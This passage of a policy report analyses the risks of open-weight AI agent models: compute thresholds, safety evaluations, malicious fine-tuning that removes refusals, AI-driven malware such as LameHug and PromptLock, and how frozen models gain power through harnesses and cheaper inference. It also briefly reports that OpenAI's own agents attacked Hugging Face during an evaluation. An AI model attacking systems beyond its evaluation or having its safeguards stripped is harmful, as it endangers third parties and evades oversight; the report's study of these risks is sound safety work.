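where A is the number of active weights and T is the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the line. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion active weights and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the threshold. Llama 3.1 is a chat model with basic function calling, and Moonshot AI trained K2 specifically to act. An open-weight model has therefore crossed the EU's numerical threshold, but crossing it is poor evidence that a model is a dangerous agent. The Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds.

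A developer whose model is in the systemic-risk category must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it against theft. Open-source models are not exempt, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The same article says Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which sets out one way to meet these duties.

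### Which open-weight developers publish thresholds

In a December 2025 review, METR listed twelve companies with published safety policies. The list included OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, which have all released open-weight agent models, and Amazon, which released one called Ergo a year later. Mistral was not on the list, although it had signed the Seoul commitments.

No Chinese company was on the list either. Z.ai had signed in Seoul, but when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 it reported no results of its own for hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, according to CAISI. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make a similar complaint about DeepSeek and Alibaba, which released models about as capable as OpenAI's gpt-oss within weeks of its release but presented no comparable evaluations.

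The closest Chinese equivalent comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also publishes open-weight models. In July 2025 the laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk. The laboratory then tested a range of Chinese and American models against it. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. The laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The framework does not bind the companies that make Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM.

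DeepSeek has since set its own safety conditions for publishing its most capable models, but whether they include measurable capability levels is unconfirmed. If they don't, outsiders won't be able to tell whether a release meets them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI has published the most direct attempt to test whether an open-weight model could cross a danger threshold after release. It delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing and described the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as possible, as a well-equipped attacker with the weights might, and called this method malicious fine-tuning.

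They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing by rewarding answers that complied with harmful requests. For biology, they used reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks related to creating a threat, and let it browse the web during training. For hacking, they trained it in a coding environment to solve capture-the-flag puzzles, which require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared its performance with that of closed models and other open ones.

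The altered gpt-oss did worse than the closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both fields, but the margin was small in some biology tests. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about troubleshooting and the practical knowledge that laboratory workers rarely write down. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Kimi K2 scored about the same, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. However, answering written questions is easier than doing the work in a laboratory.

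OpenAI thought releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological help available from open models, but not enough to advance the frontier much. Zhang writes that OpenAI found the release could add new biological capabilities, while Özcan and colleagues write that OpenAI judged gpt-oss not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Both are partly right. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model in its ordinary form came close to the maliciously trained gpt-oss. OpenAI did not give the existing models the same training, so an attacker who did might get more out of them than the comparison suggests.

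This is strong evidence that gpt-oss was below High in August 2025, because OpenAI had the expertise and computing power that most attackers lack. But OpenAI judged marginal risk, so a more dangerous model could pass the same test once other open models improve. Özcan and colleagues call the baseline a moving target and object that no outside body supervised the decision. The threshold was also close. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning version as High in biology as a precaution.

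### Meta's decision on Muse Spark Open

Meta has revealed less about its largest open-weight release. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says the model met the release requirements in the company's framework. The model card gives detailed results, and Meta promised a full evaluation report later. The announcement does not rate the model in each field or describe any test of what a malicious user could do with the weights.

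In April, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* set out a framework covering chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and loss of control. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) found that version 1.1, an earlier model in the series, had reached the high-risk threshold before safeguards. Its loss-of-control rating was "moderate or lower", so the high rating must have come from the other two fields. Meta released version 1.1 as a hosted service after adding several layers of safeguards that it judged had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" in every field.

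Muse Spark Open appears to be version 1.2, whose weights Meta promised in August. If it is at least as capable as version 1.1, Meta may have released the weights of a model that it would rate as high-risk without safeguards. This would not be the case if Meta removed dangerous knowledge before release or found that the new version was weaker in those fields. The only safeguard Meta describes in the announcement is additional safety training, which anyone with the weights can remove.

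The much smaller Muse Glimmer raises less concern, since Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* model card rates its chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower". Meta's board now decides whether new models meet safety criteria that the board itself has approved, according to reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ*. Mark Zuckerberg objected to the Trump administration's voluntary 30-day review of new models and proposed instead that laboratories share unfinished versions with the government during training. Officials could then test an open-weight model before its irreversible release, but the company would still decide whether to release it.

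### GLM-5.2 and sensitive biology questions

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered a smaller share of them than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. It answered a much larger share than the American models, and in more detail. Publicly known jailbreaks did not help much and often made its answers less detailed.

CAISI tested the American models with their public safeguards on, including any outer filters that block dangerous topics, and GLM-5.2 with only its built-in safety training. The comparison fairly shows what an ordinary user can get from each model, but it doesn't separate the effect of the companies' filters from that of the models' own training. CAISI treats the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, because it did not test versions with the safety training removed.

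CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the test measures the model's willingness to help rather than its ability, and a long, confident but wrong answer would count as dangerous. The available evidence of GLM-5.2's scientific ability is indirect. It scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 74.5% on olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-5.5 scored 95.5% and 79.0%, respectively.

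CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had treated as High in biology and chemistry. But CAISI's overall score combines science with software, mathematics and hacking, and includes no test of weapons work. The similarity is a good reason to give GLM-5.2 the kind of malicious fine-tuning test that OpenAI gave gpt-oss, but it does not show that GLM-5.2 reaches High. No such test of GLM-5.2 is publicly known.

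### Does GLM-5.2 belong in the same cyber category as GPT-5.3-Codex?

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first model it had treated that way. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but could not rule it out. In July, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed comparably to GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's 70 narrow hacking tasks. This does not establish that GLM-5.2 has reached High, because the tasks were narrow and OpenAI had not confirmed that GPT-5.3-Codex reached that level.

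The comparison does support the weaker conclusion that a developer who applied OpenAI's precaution consistently and had only these results would have no good reason to treat GLM-5.2 as safer than GPT-5.3-Codex. When AISI repeated its evaluation with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, the open models still matched the same closed models.

The comparison is weakest on the eight expert tasks, at which each model made only 40 attempts in all. If a model's true success rate were 50% and every attempt were independent, its measured rate would have a standard error of

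√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 8 percentage points.

But attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. If they always did, there would be only eight independent results, and the standard error would be about 18 points. Two models could therefore look equal on the expert tasks while differing considerably in skill.

AISI's narrow tasks also test component skills rather than the abilities OpenAI's definition requires. A model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Solving one puzzle doesn't show that a model can combine twenty such steps. On the 32-step cyber range, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which is older than GPT-5.3-Codex.

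GLM-5.2 has therefore matched, on one kind of test, a model that OpenAI could not rule out as High. That is evidence that GLM-5.2 might be at High and that Z.ai should have tested it before release, but it does not establish that either model is at High. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking tests, so the comparison is not evidence about biological weapons.

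Kimi K3 is a stronger candidate for High because it completed that range once. But the British and American evaluators limited their conclusion to weakly defended systems, while OpenAI's definition refers to reasonably hardened ones. No public evidence yet shows that an open-weight model meets all of OpenAI's definition.

### Recorded attacks

The clearest confirmed case of misuse dates from July 2025, when CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported that attackers had emailed government bodies a program called LameHug. The program sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight Alibaba model hosted by Hugging Face, and ran the Windows commands the model returned. The commands collected details of the computer and searched its folders for documents, which the program sent to the attackers. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group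 that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence.

LameHug misused an open-weight model in a live attack, but the model was not acting as a full agent. The attackers had set the instructions in advance, and the model did not use the results of one command to choose the next. An ordinary script could have done the same job. Because LameHug used a hosted copy, Hugging Face could have cut off access, which it could not have done if the attackers had run the model themselves.

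PromptLock, ransomware that the security company ESET described in August 2025, was an academic prototype, not an attack. It used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write scripts for finding, stealing and encrypting files, and seemed to be the first ransomware driven by a local AI model. Researchers at New York University explained after ESET's report that they had built it. The case shows that the design can work and that security companies can mistake a research prototype for criminal malware.

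A campaign in early 2026 is harder to classify. Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, mostly by trying weak passwords on management pages exposed to the internet. Amazon didn't name the services. The security blog Cyber and Ramen examined files on the attacker's server and reported that the attacker had sent information about victims to DeepSeek for attack planning and used Claude's coding agent to run hacking tools. If that is right, a model from an open-weight family was used in a real campaign, but probably through a hosted service, and a closed model carried out more of the actions.

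The best-documented attacks by AI agents have involved closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making a handful of decisions in each intrusion. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack.

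This pattern partly reflects which attacks developers can observe. Anthropic discovered the Chinese campaign because it could read the requests passing through its servers, and it could then close the accounts. An attacker who ran GLM-5.2 on a private machine would leave traces on the victim's network, but those might not reveal which model, if any, had produced the commands. The lack of a confirmed attack by an open-weight agent is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

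Such an attack has also become feasible only recently. The campaign that Anthropic uncovered took place in September 2025, before it released Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 on AISI's range. An open-weight model roughly as strong as the one those attackers used has therefore been available since about June 2026 at the latest. The attackers also depended on a harness they had built around Claude Code, so a group repeating the campaign with GLM-5.2 would need similar engineering skill.

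The public record contains even less about biological weapons, with no confirmed case of anyone using an open-weight model to make one. An attempt would take longer than a cyberattack because it needs materials and laboratory work, and the group responsible would try to keep it secret.

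## Does a released model stay dangerous if nobody trains it further?

A frozen model, meaning a released model whose weights nobody changes again, could still become more or less dangerous. Kimi K3's files will hold the same 2.8 trillion numbers in 2030 as in July 2026, but by then its harness, the cost of running it and the systems it might attack will all have changed.

Absolute danger is what someone can do with the model on a fixed task, such as attacking a simulated network that nobody updates. It can't fall over time, because a user who finds that a new harness works worse can go back to the old one. Relative danger is what someone can do with the model against real targets at a given time. It falls when defences improve faster than the ways of using the model.

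### Better harnesses and tools

Several experiments in 2026 kept a model's weights fixed and changed only the harness. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three open-weight models improve their own harnesses. Each model attempted a set of tasks in a minimal harness, software grouped its failures by cause, and the same model then proposed small changes to prevent them. A change was kept only if it raised the score on at least one of two groups of tasks and lowered it on neither. The changes for GLM-5 mainly preserved its settings from one command to the next, while those for MiniMax M2.5 stopped unproductive sequences of tool calls early.

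In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop on small Qwen models planning multi-day trips, but had a stronger model, Kimi K3, write the changes. *SIA* (2026) covers harness changes for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, Mitra and Saluja (2026) had a larger model write advice for a nine-billion-weight Qwen model handling customer-service cases.

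| Study | Fixed model | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GLM-5 | Command-line jobs | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | MiniMax M2.5 | Command-line jobs | 40.5% | 61.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Command-line jobs | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Tian and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | Trip planning (0 to 1) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Tian and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Trip planning (0 to 1) | 0.32 | 0.44 |
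| *SIA* | gpt-oss-120b | Legal questions | 13.5% | 50.0% |
| *SIA* | gpt-oss-120b | Speeding up a program (reward) | 0.105 | 0.120 |
| Mitra and Saluja | Qwen3.5-9B | Customer-service conversations | 82.9% | 81.6% |

Tian and colleagues show why the gains stop. A trip plan that the model never delivers scores zero, so the overall score is

S = r × q,

where r is the share of attempts that deliver a plan and q is the average score of the delivered plans. On the tasks used for development, the smaller Qwen model at first delivered 59% of its plans, with an average score of 0.266, which gives about 0.16 overall. A harness that only made it finish every time could raise the total to 0.266 and no further. In practice delivery rose to 88% and the average score to 0.332, which gives 0.29.

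The better harness cut the share of attempts that failed through loops or exhausted step limits from 64% to 37%. But the share that failed because the model delivered a poor plan rose from 10% to 28%, since more attempts got far enough to deliver one. On the larger Qwen model, further training cut such failures from about 25% of attempts to about 5%. Poor plans therefore roughly mark the limit of what a better harness can do for a frozen model. In three of Tian and colleagues' nine series of experiments, harness changes brought no improvement.

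Repeated changes also bring diminishing returns. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes a commercial agent in which the first round of changes raised accuracy from 82.4% to 92.1% and the second raised it to 92.6%. The third and fourth rounds made the agent worse on at least one measure, so the developers kept the second version.

Zhang and colleagues' large gains probably overstate what most users would get. The starting harness was minimal, and the researchers used the scores in the table to decide which changes to keep. Those scores all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 42, so the test was probably small. In Mitra and Saluja's stricter comparison, advice based on the model's own mistakes raised accuracy on isolated decisions from 70.3% to 80.9%, but advice written without seeing those mistakes produced about 60% of that gain. In full conversations,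 the advice made no measurable difference.

New tools may matter more than better instructions. Tian and colleagues found that most of the gain came from components that gave the model something extra, such as a running record of the task or a new tool, and little from rules that blocked bad behaviour. A tool can also let a model attempt a task that it could not attempt alone. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a GPT-4 agent that synthesised several chemicals using web search and a laboratory robot it controlled.

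Newer models can also improve the harnesses of older ones. In *RSIGym* (2026), Claude Opus 5 raised a fixed model's score on command-line tasks from 6 out of 30 to 10 out of 30 by changing that model's harness. A model can therefore benefit from later progress in AI even if its weights stay the same.

### More tokens and more attempts

A user can also let the same model work for longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent closed model, with 2.5 million tokens per task, could complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes, succeeding 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, it could complete tasks that take about four hours equally reliably. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

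AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that the success rate rises by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubles:

p(T) ≈ p₀ + b × log₂(T / T₀),

where p₀ is the success rate at a starting budget T₀, T is the larger budget and b is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That budget is 25 times as large, or about 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 points. Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average.

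The gains depend heavily on the type of work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six closed models with much larger budgets than usual. It also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that had the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Test | Increase in budget (tokens) | Gain from the increase | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
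|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line jobs) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 67.3% | 70.1% |

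Separate attempts help most with short questions, because each new attempt is a fresh guess. On the long jobs, ten attempts beat a single attempt only near the largest token budgets, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. This is easy in hacking, where an exploit either works or fails, and much harder with a research question.

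Weaker models gain less from more tokens. AISI found smaller gains for older models on its hacking tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on The Last Ones before it used up its token budget. Crosley reports in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that the open-weight GLM-5.2 also stopped improving, while the strongest closed models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Someone who keeps GLM-5.2 therefore can't match a stronger model just by paying for longer runs.

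Copies can also attack many targets at once without cooperating. If a model breaks into 1% of small companies, 1,000 copies aimed at 1,000 companies would succeed about ten times. There is much less evidence that copies of a frozen open-weight model can cooperate on one difficult target. The clearest case of large-scale cooperation, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, involved OpenAI's own agents.

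### Cheaper hardware and faster software

Faster chips and better software let a user afford more tokens without changing what the weights compute. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those that match its own output. Google researchers introduced the method in 2022 and reported that it ran a model two to three times as fast with identical output.

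If the cost of running a model halves every year, a user who spends the same amount can buy twice as many tokens each year. Using the figures in AISI's example, the success rate would rise by about 5.4 percentage points a year until the model reached its plateau. Going from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million, a factor of 20, would take a little over four years. Costs could fall faster or slower than this, but they are clearly falling.

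Cheaper hardware also lets more people run a large model without a host, even though the model gets no better at any task. Kimi K3 needs eighteen 80-gigabyte chips at four bits per weight, but would need only five if each chip held 320 gigabytes.

### The compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare a better prompt that adds ten points on a mathematics test with a better harness that adds five on a programming test. Davidson and colleagues dealt with this in 2023 by converting each improvement into the extra training that would have produced it. Their method has four steps:

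1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C and measure its performance.
2. Apply the improvement and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate the amount of training computation, C′, that an unimproved model would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C to get the compute-equivalent gain.

The version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights scored higher on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, with solved examples in its prompt than the 175-billion-weight version did without them. OpenAI trained both on the same amount of text, so training the larger one took about 175 / 6.7 ≈ 26 times as much computation. Adding solved examples therefore raised the smaller model's score more than a 26-fold increase in training computation did.

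Davidson and colleagues also included improvements that needed further training, such as teaching a model to use a browser, but the table covers only cases where the weights stayed the same.

| Improvement | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Increase in running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE | Over 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Two other language tests | About 2 | 5 to 50 times |
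| Step-by-step reasoning | Two sets of mathematical word problems | About 9 | Up to 10 times |
| An agent that searches among many possible solutions | Short programming problems | Over 10 | About 80 times |
| 1,000 times as many candidate solutions | Competition programming | Over 100 | About 1,000 times |

These numbers are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other researchers' published results, which tend to favour tests on which a method works well. A gain can also look large because extra training barely helps on that test. They warn that a gain on one test is weak evidence of a gain on others, and that several gains probably can't be multiplied together.

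The figures also describe models from 2023 and earlier. Developers now train many models to reason step by step, so telling a 2026 model to do so helps much less. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped newer models less than older ones on all five tests they used for that comparison. Recent open-weight agents would therefore probably gain less from these methods than GPT-3 did.

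Later work supports the idea that running a model for longer can partly replace training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates that cutting training computation by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much computation to run the model. Cutting it by a factor of 100 would then require about 630 times as much, which is close to the competition-programming case. But MIRI also found that performance levels off, and that models with more training score higher for any given amount of computation used to run them.

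Later improvements can make a model more dangerous, so Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which developers apply safeguards before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Developers of open-weight models have to allow for these improvements before release. Limits on training computation, like those Aguirre proposes, don't measure the gains from later improvements.

### Knowledge with a cut-off date

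A model's weights contain nothing about software flaws discovered after its training data ends. A harness with web access can partly make up for this by adding the published description of a new flaw to the model's input, but the model still has to work out how to exploit it.

The strongest closed models can do much worse on recent flaws than on familiar ones. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the results OpenAI published for that model, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version built from flaws of the previous three months. Astra may have learned about some of the older flaws during training, or the recent ones may be harder. Either way, much of its skill carried over to new flaws. A weaker model that is no longer trained would probably lose more of its skill, since Kimi K3 gained full control on none of the original 41 flaws.

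Changes in ordinary software also make a released model less effective. Suppose an agent uses a command with an option that a later version has renamed. The command fails, the harness returns the error message, and the agent looks up the new name. One such change adds a few steps, but many of them make a task much longer. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time and a 40-step task 67%. A harness that supplies current instructions would prevent much of this.

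### One model against two networks

Suppose two companies run the same software, and researchers publish four serious flaws in it every month, each with a fix. An attacker has a frozen model and a harness that looks up new flaws. For each flaw, the model has a 5% chance of producing a working exploit. These numbers are invented, and the real chance varies widely with the software. For comparison, Kimi K2 Thinking solved about half of CAISI's tasks on known flaws.

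One company installs every fix once a month. A flaw stays open there for half a month on average, so about two are open at any time. If the attacker tries once, at a random moment, the chance that at least one exploit works is

1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%.

The other company has stopped installing fixes. After m months it has 4m open flaws, and the chance is

1 − 0.95^(4m).

| Months since the neglected company's last update | Open flaws there | Chance against the neglected company | Chance against the company that patches monthly |
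|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 19% | 10% |
| 3 | 12 | 46% | 10% |
| 6 | 24 | 71% | 10% |
| 12 | 48 | 91% | 10% |

The model is identical in every row. After a year, it is no more dangerous to the company that patches than it was after a month, but it is nearly five times as dangerous to the neglected company. If a better harness doubled the chance of success per flaw to 10%, the attacker's chance against the company that patches would rise to 19%. Without web access, the model could use only the flaws covered in its training data, which the company that patches fixed long ago.

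Monthly patching protects much less against an attacker who keeps trying. Someone who ran the model all year and tried each flaw on the day researchers published it would get 48 chances against both companies and a 91% chance of at least one working exploit. Patching stops that attacker only if the company installs the fix before the model finishes the exploit. Cheaper tokens make constant attempts more affordable, so careful companies would need to patch faster.

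The example leaves out the steps of an attack that come after a working exploit, when a company with staff watching its network might stop the intruder. It also leaves out that a model that can't exploit one flaw in a program will often fail on similar ones, so the neglected company's risk would rise more slowly than in the table.

### Defenders with newer models

A released model that nobody trains further stays the same, while defenders can switch to newer models. One generation can make a large difference, as in Irregular's FrontierCyber test of finding new flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra more than quadrupled the rate on easy challenges and at least doubled the other two. A software company that ran the newer model on its own code could fix many flaws before anyone with an older model found them.

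Because its weights are public, a company can also run the frozen model against its own network, see which attacks work and block them. Attackers can improve their harness afterwards, so the company would have to repeat the test.

These advantages only help organisations that act on what they find. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares models at fixed levels of cost and reports that extra spending affects performance on hacking puzzles differently from performance on investigations of past attacks. Results on the hacking puzzles improved with more computation. A defender who matches an attacker's budget therefore can't assume they will get the same improvement.

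### How quickly people abandon old models

Most users move to newer models quickly. Interest in a new model on Hugging Face lasts only weeks on average, and Longpre and colleagues note that better versions usually appear well within a year. Over seven months in 2025, Meta's models went from processing more than a third of open-model tokens on OpenRouter to ranking outside the ten most used.

Download counts can overstate how much an old model is used because they include automatic downloads, while market shares can understate it when the market is growing. OpenRouter's weekly total grew more than 300-fold between January 2025 and late September 2026, from about half a trillion tokens. A model that stayed at 50 billion tokens a week would have fallen from 10% of the total to 0.03%.

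People can return to an old model if they have a reason, even after a real fall in use. All of this evidence also comes from a period when developers released better models every few weeks. If a rule stopped new releases, no better models would replace the best existing ones, and users would lose their main reason to leave them. Kimi K3.1 Pro might then stay in use for years. The same rule could leave fewer casual users by removing the model from popular hosts, but people determined to use it for harm would have no better model to switch to.

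### Tasks that do not age

Some harmful uses depend very little on current software. A scam exploits a person's judgement, which no company can fix with an update. Davidson and colleagues mention a 2023 agent that researched a person online and drafted a tailored phishing email, though with serious mistakes. A frozen model that can already write a convincing message will still be able to write one in ten years. Banks can add payment checks and people can learn to recognise a particular trick, so relative danger may fall somewhat. But the attacker can change the story in the prompt, which takes far less effort than training a model.

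An agent that nobody trains further can still threaten neglected systems. Many small organisations run old equipment that its makers no longer update, and some owners never change weak passwords. The attacker who broke into more than 600 firewalls in early 2026 relied mostly on weak passwords, which a software update would not have corrected. Leaked hacking tools have stayed useful for years largely because so many systems are neglected. A frozen agent can try these methods on thousands of systems, and its knowledge of an old device stays accurate because the device doesn't change.

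Scientific knowledge also goes out of date slowly. The properties of a known poison or pathogen don't change, so any correct help a frozen model can give with one will stay correct. Better screening of orders for dangerous materials, faster detection and new treatments could still reduce the harm if governments and laboratories put them in place.

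## How have earlier controls dealt with stocks already in circulation?

Governments have often restricted things that people already owned in large numbers. Some exempted existing items, while others bought them back, required their destruction, or ended production and waited for the stock to run down. These methods have worked badly on software but fairly well on some physical goods, though often over decades.

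Attrition, the shrinking of a stock through wear, loss or disuse, sets the pace when officials leave existing items alone. If a stock starts with N₀ items, loses a share d of them each year and gains a share g from manufacture, imports or copying, then after t years it holds

N(t) = N₀ × (1 − d + g)ᵗ.

A ban on new items is meant to stop additions to the stock. If owners then lose or wear out 5% of the items each year, about 60% of the stock remains after ten years and 36% after twenty. Model files are different because very few are lost or wear out, and holders can make as many copies as they like.

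### American machine guns after 1986

Since 1934, American law has required owners to register machine guns and pay a tax on transfers. In 1986, Congress closed the civilian market to any machine gun not lawfully owned before 19 May of that year. Owners of guns that met the cutoff can still sell them to buyers who pass the federal checks.

The government could freeze the civilian stock of machine guns fairly easily because it already had a register of each gun's serial number and owner. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) keeps the register, and its *Firearms Commerce in the United States* (2025) counts 782,958 machine guns as of May 2024. Most of these are not grandfathered guns. Manufacturers, dealers and police forces can still register new ones, so the total grew from 638,260 in February 2018 although private collectors could add none. In response to a records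 request in 2016, ATF put the number that civilians could buy and sell at about 176,000.

After the 1986 ban on new machine guns fixed the supply, the price of a transferable M16 rifle rose from about a thousand dollars in the 1980s to well over $20,000. Very few killings with lawfully registered machine guns are on record, but they were already rare before the ban, when owners had to register their guns and pay a tax. The ban therefore can't explain much of their rarity.

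Criminals also obtained automatic weapons by using conversion devices, small parts that make an ordinary pistol fire automatically. Federal law treats the part itself as a machine gun, even when it is not fitted to a gun, but people can still buy the parts online or make them on a 3D printer. ATF reported 814 recovered devices for 2012 to 2016 and 5,454 for 2017 to 2021. Similarly, a harness is a cheap addition to a language model that turns a chatbot into an agent.

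Grandfathering contained the older guns because their number couldn't grow and each had its own serial number. Copies of a model all have the same hash, so regulators could not use a register to tell an exempt copy from one made yesterday.

### Magazines exempted from the 1994 ban

In 1994 Congress banned certain semi-automatic guns, which it called assault weapons, and ammunition magazines holding more than ten rounds. The ban was to last ten years, and it exempted guns and magazines made before 13 September 1994. Koper, Woods and Roth (2004) studied the results for the Justice Department in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*. When the ban began, Americans owned more than 1.5 million of the banned guns, and the gun industry estimated that 25 million of the larger magazines were available.

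The stock of magazines also kept growing because importers could bring in foreign magazines if they certified that the magazines predated the ban, and officials had little way to check. New magazines had to carry serial numbers, but a foreign factory could leave the number off to make a new magazine look old. Importers brought in 4.8 million between 1994 and 2000. They had permission for 47.2 million, although some may have asked for more than they expected to find.

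Imports over those seven years averaged 2.7% of the original stock a year, so the number in circulation fell only if Americans lost or wore out magazines faster than that, and nobody measured how fast they did. Rifle magazines were probably not scarce for long, because their prices rose by more than 40% from 1993 to 1994 but returned to about their earlier level by 1998. Handgun magazines stayed more expensive than before the ban, but price is a weak deterrent for something so cheap. A magazine for the TEC-9 pistol cost about $16.50 before the ban, compared with $260 for the gun.

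In the six cities that Koper and colleagues studied, the banned assault weapons' share of gun crime fell by 17% to 72%. But at least until the late 1990s, criminals in several places used other guns with large magazines as often as before, or more often. Manufacturers could also make a banned model legal by removing features such as a folding stock. Developers could avoid a rule on agent models in the same way if it relied on labels or templates, which are easy to change.

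Data from Baltimore show how hard the effects are to measure. Guns with large magazines fell from 13.5% of all guns that police recovered in 1993 to 10.3% in 2002 and 2003. Among guns from violent crimes, the share barely fell, from 14.0% to 13.7%. But the violent-crime figures are based on only 79 guns with large magazines in the first period and 104 in the second. The change in the violent-crime share has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points, so violent criminals' use of these magazines could have fallen as much as overall use.

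Opponents argued that the banned features were largely cosmetic and that criminals seldom used such guns before or after the ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* (2004). Koper and colleagues agreed that any effect on gun violence was likely to be small, but argued that the exemptions had delayed the law's effects and that it was too early for a final judgement. Congress let the ban expire in September 2004, so the effect of a longer ban is unknown. A 2018 study by Koper and other colleagues found that high-capacity guns' share of crime guns grew by 33% to 112% after the ban ended. The ban may have begun to restrict supply, or these guns may have become more popular anyway.

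Stocking up before a ban would be even easier with models than it was with guns. Gun makers needed factories and money to increase production while Congress debated, whereas anyone who holds a model can copy it in a few hours. But a model's age is sometimes easier to prove than a gun's. If a developer published a file's hash on a known date, any file with the same hash is a copy of that release. A privately made derivative has no such record.

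### Compulsory buybacks in Australia and New Zealand

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks, Australia's federal and state governments agreed to ban pump-action shotguns and most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and to require a licence and registration for every gun. The government ran a buyback from October 1996 to September 1997, paying owners according to a published price list. Anyone who kept a banned gun after the amnesty risked prosecution.

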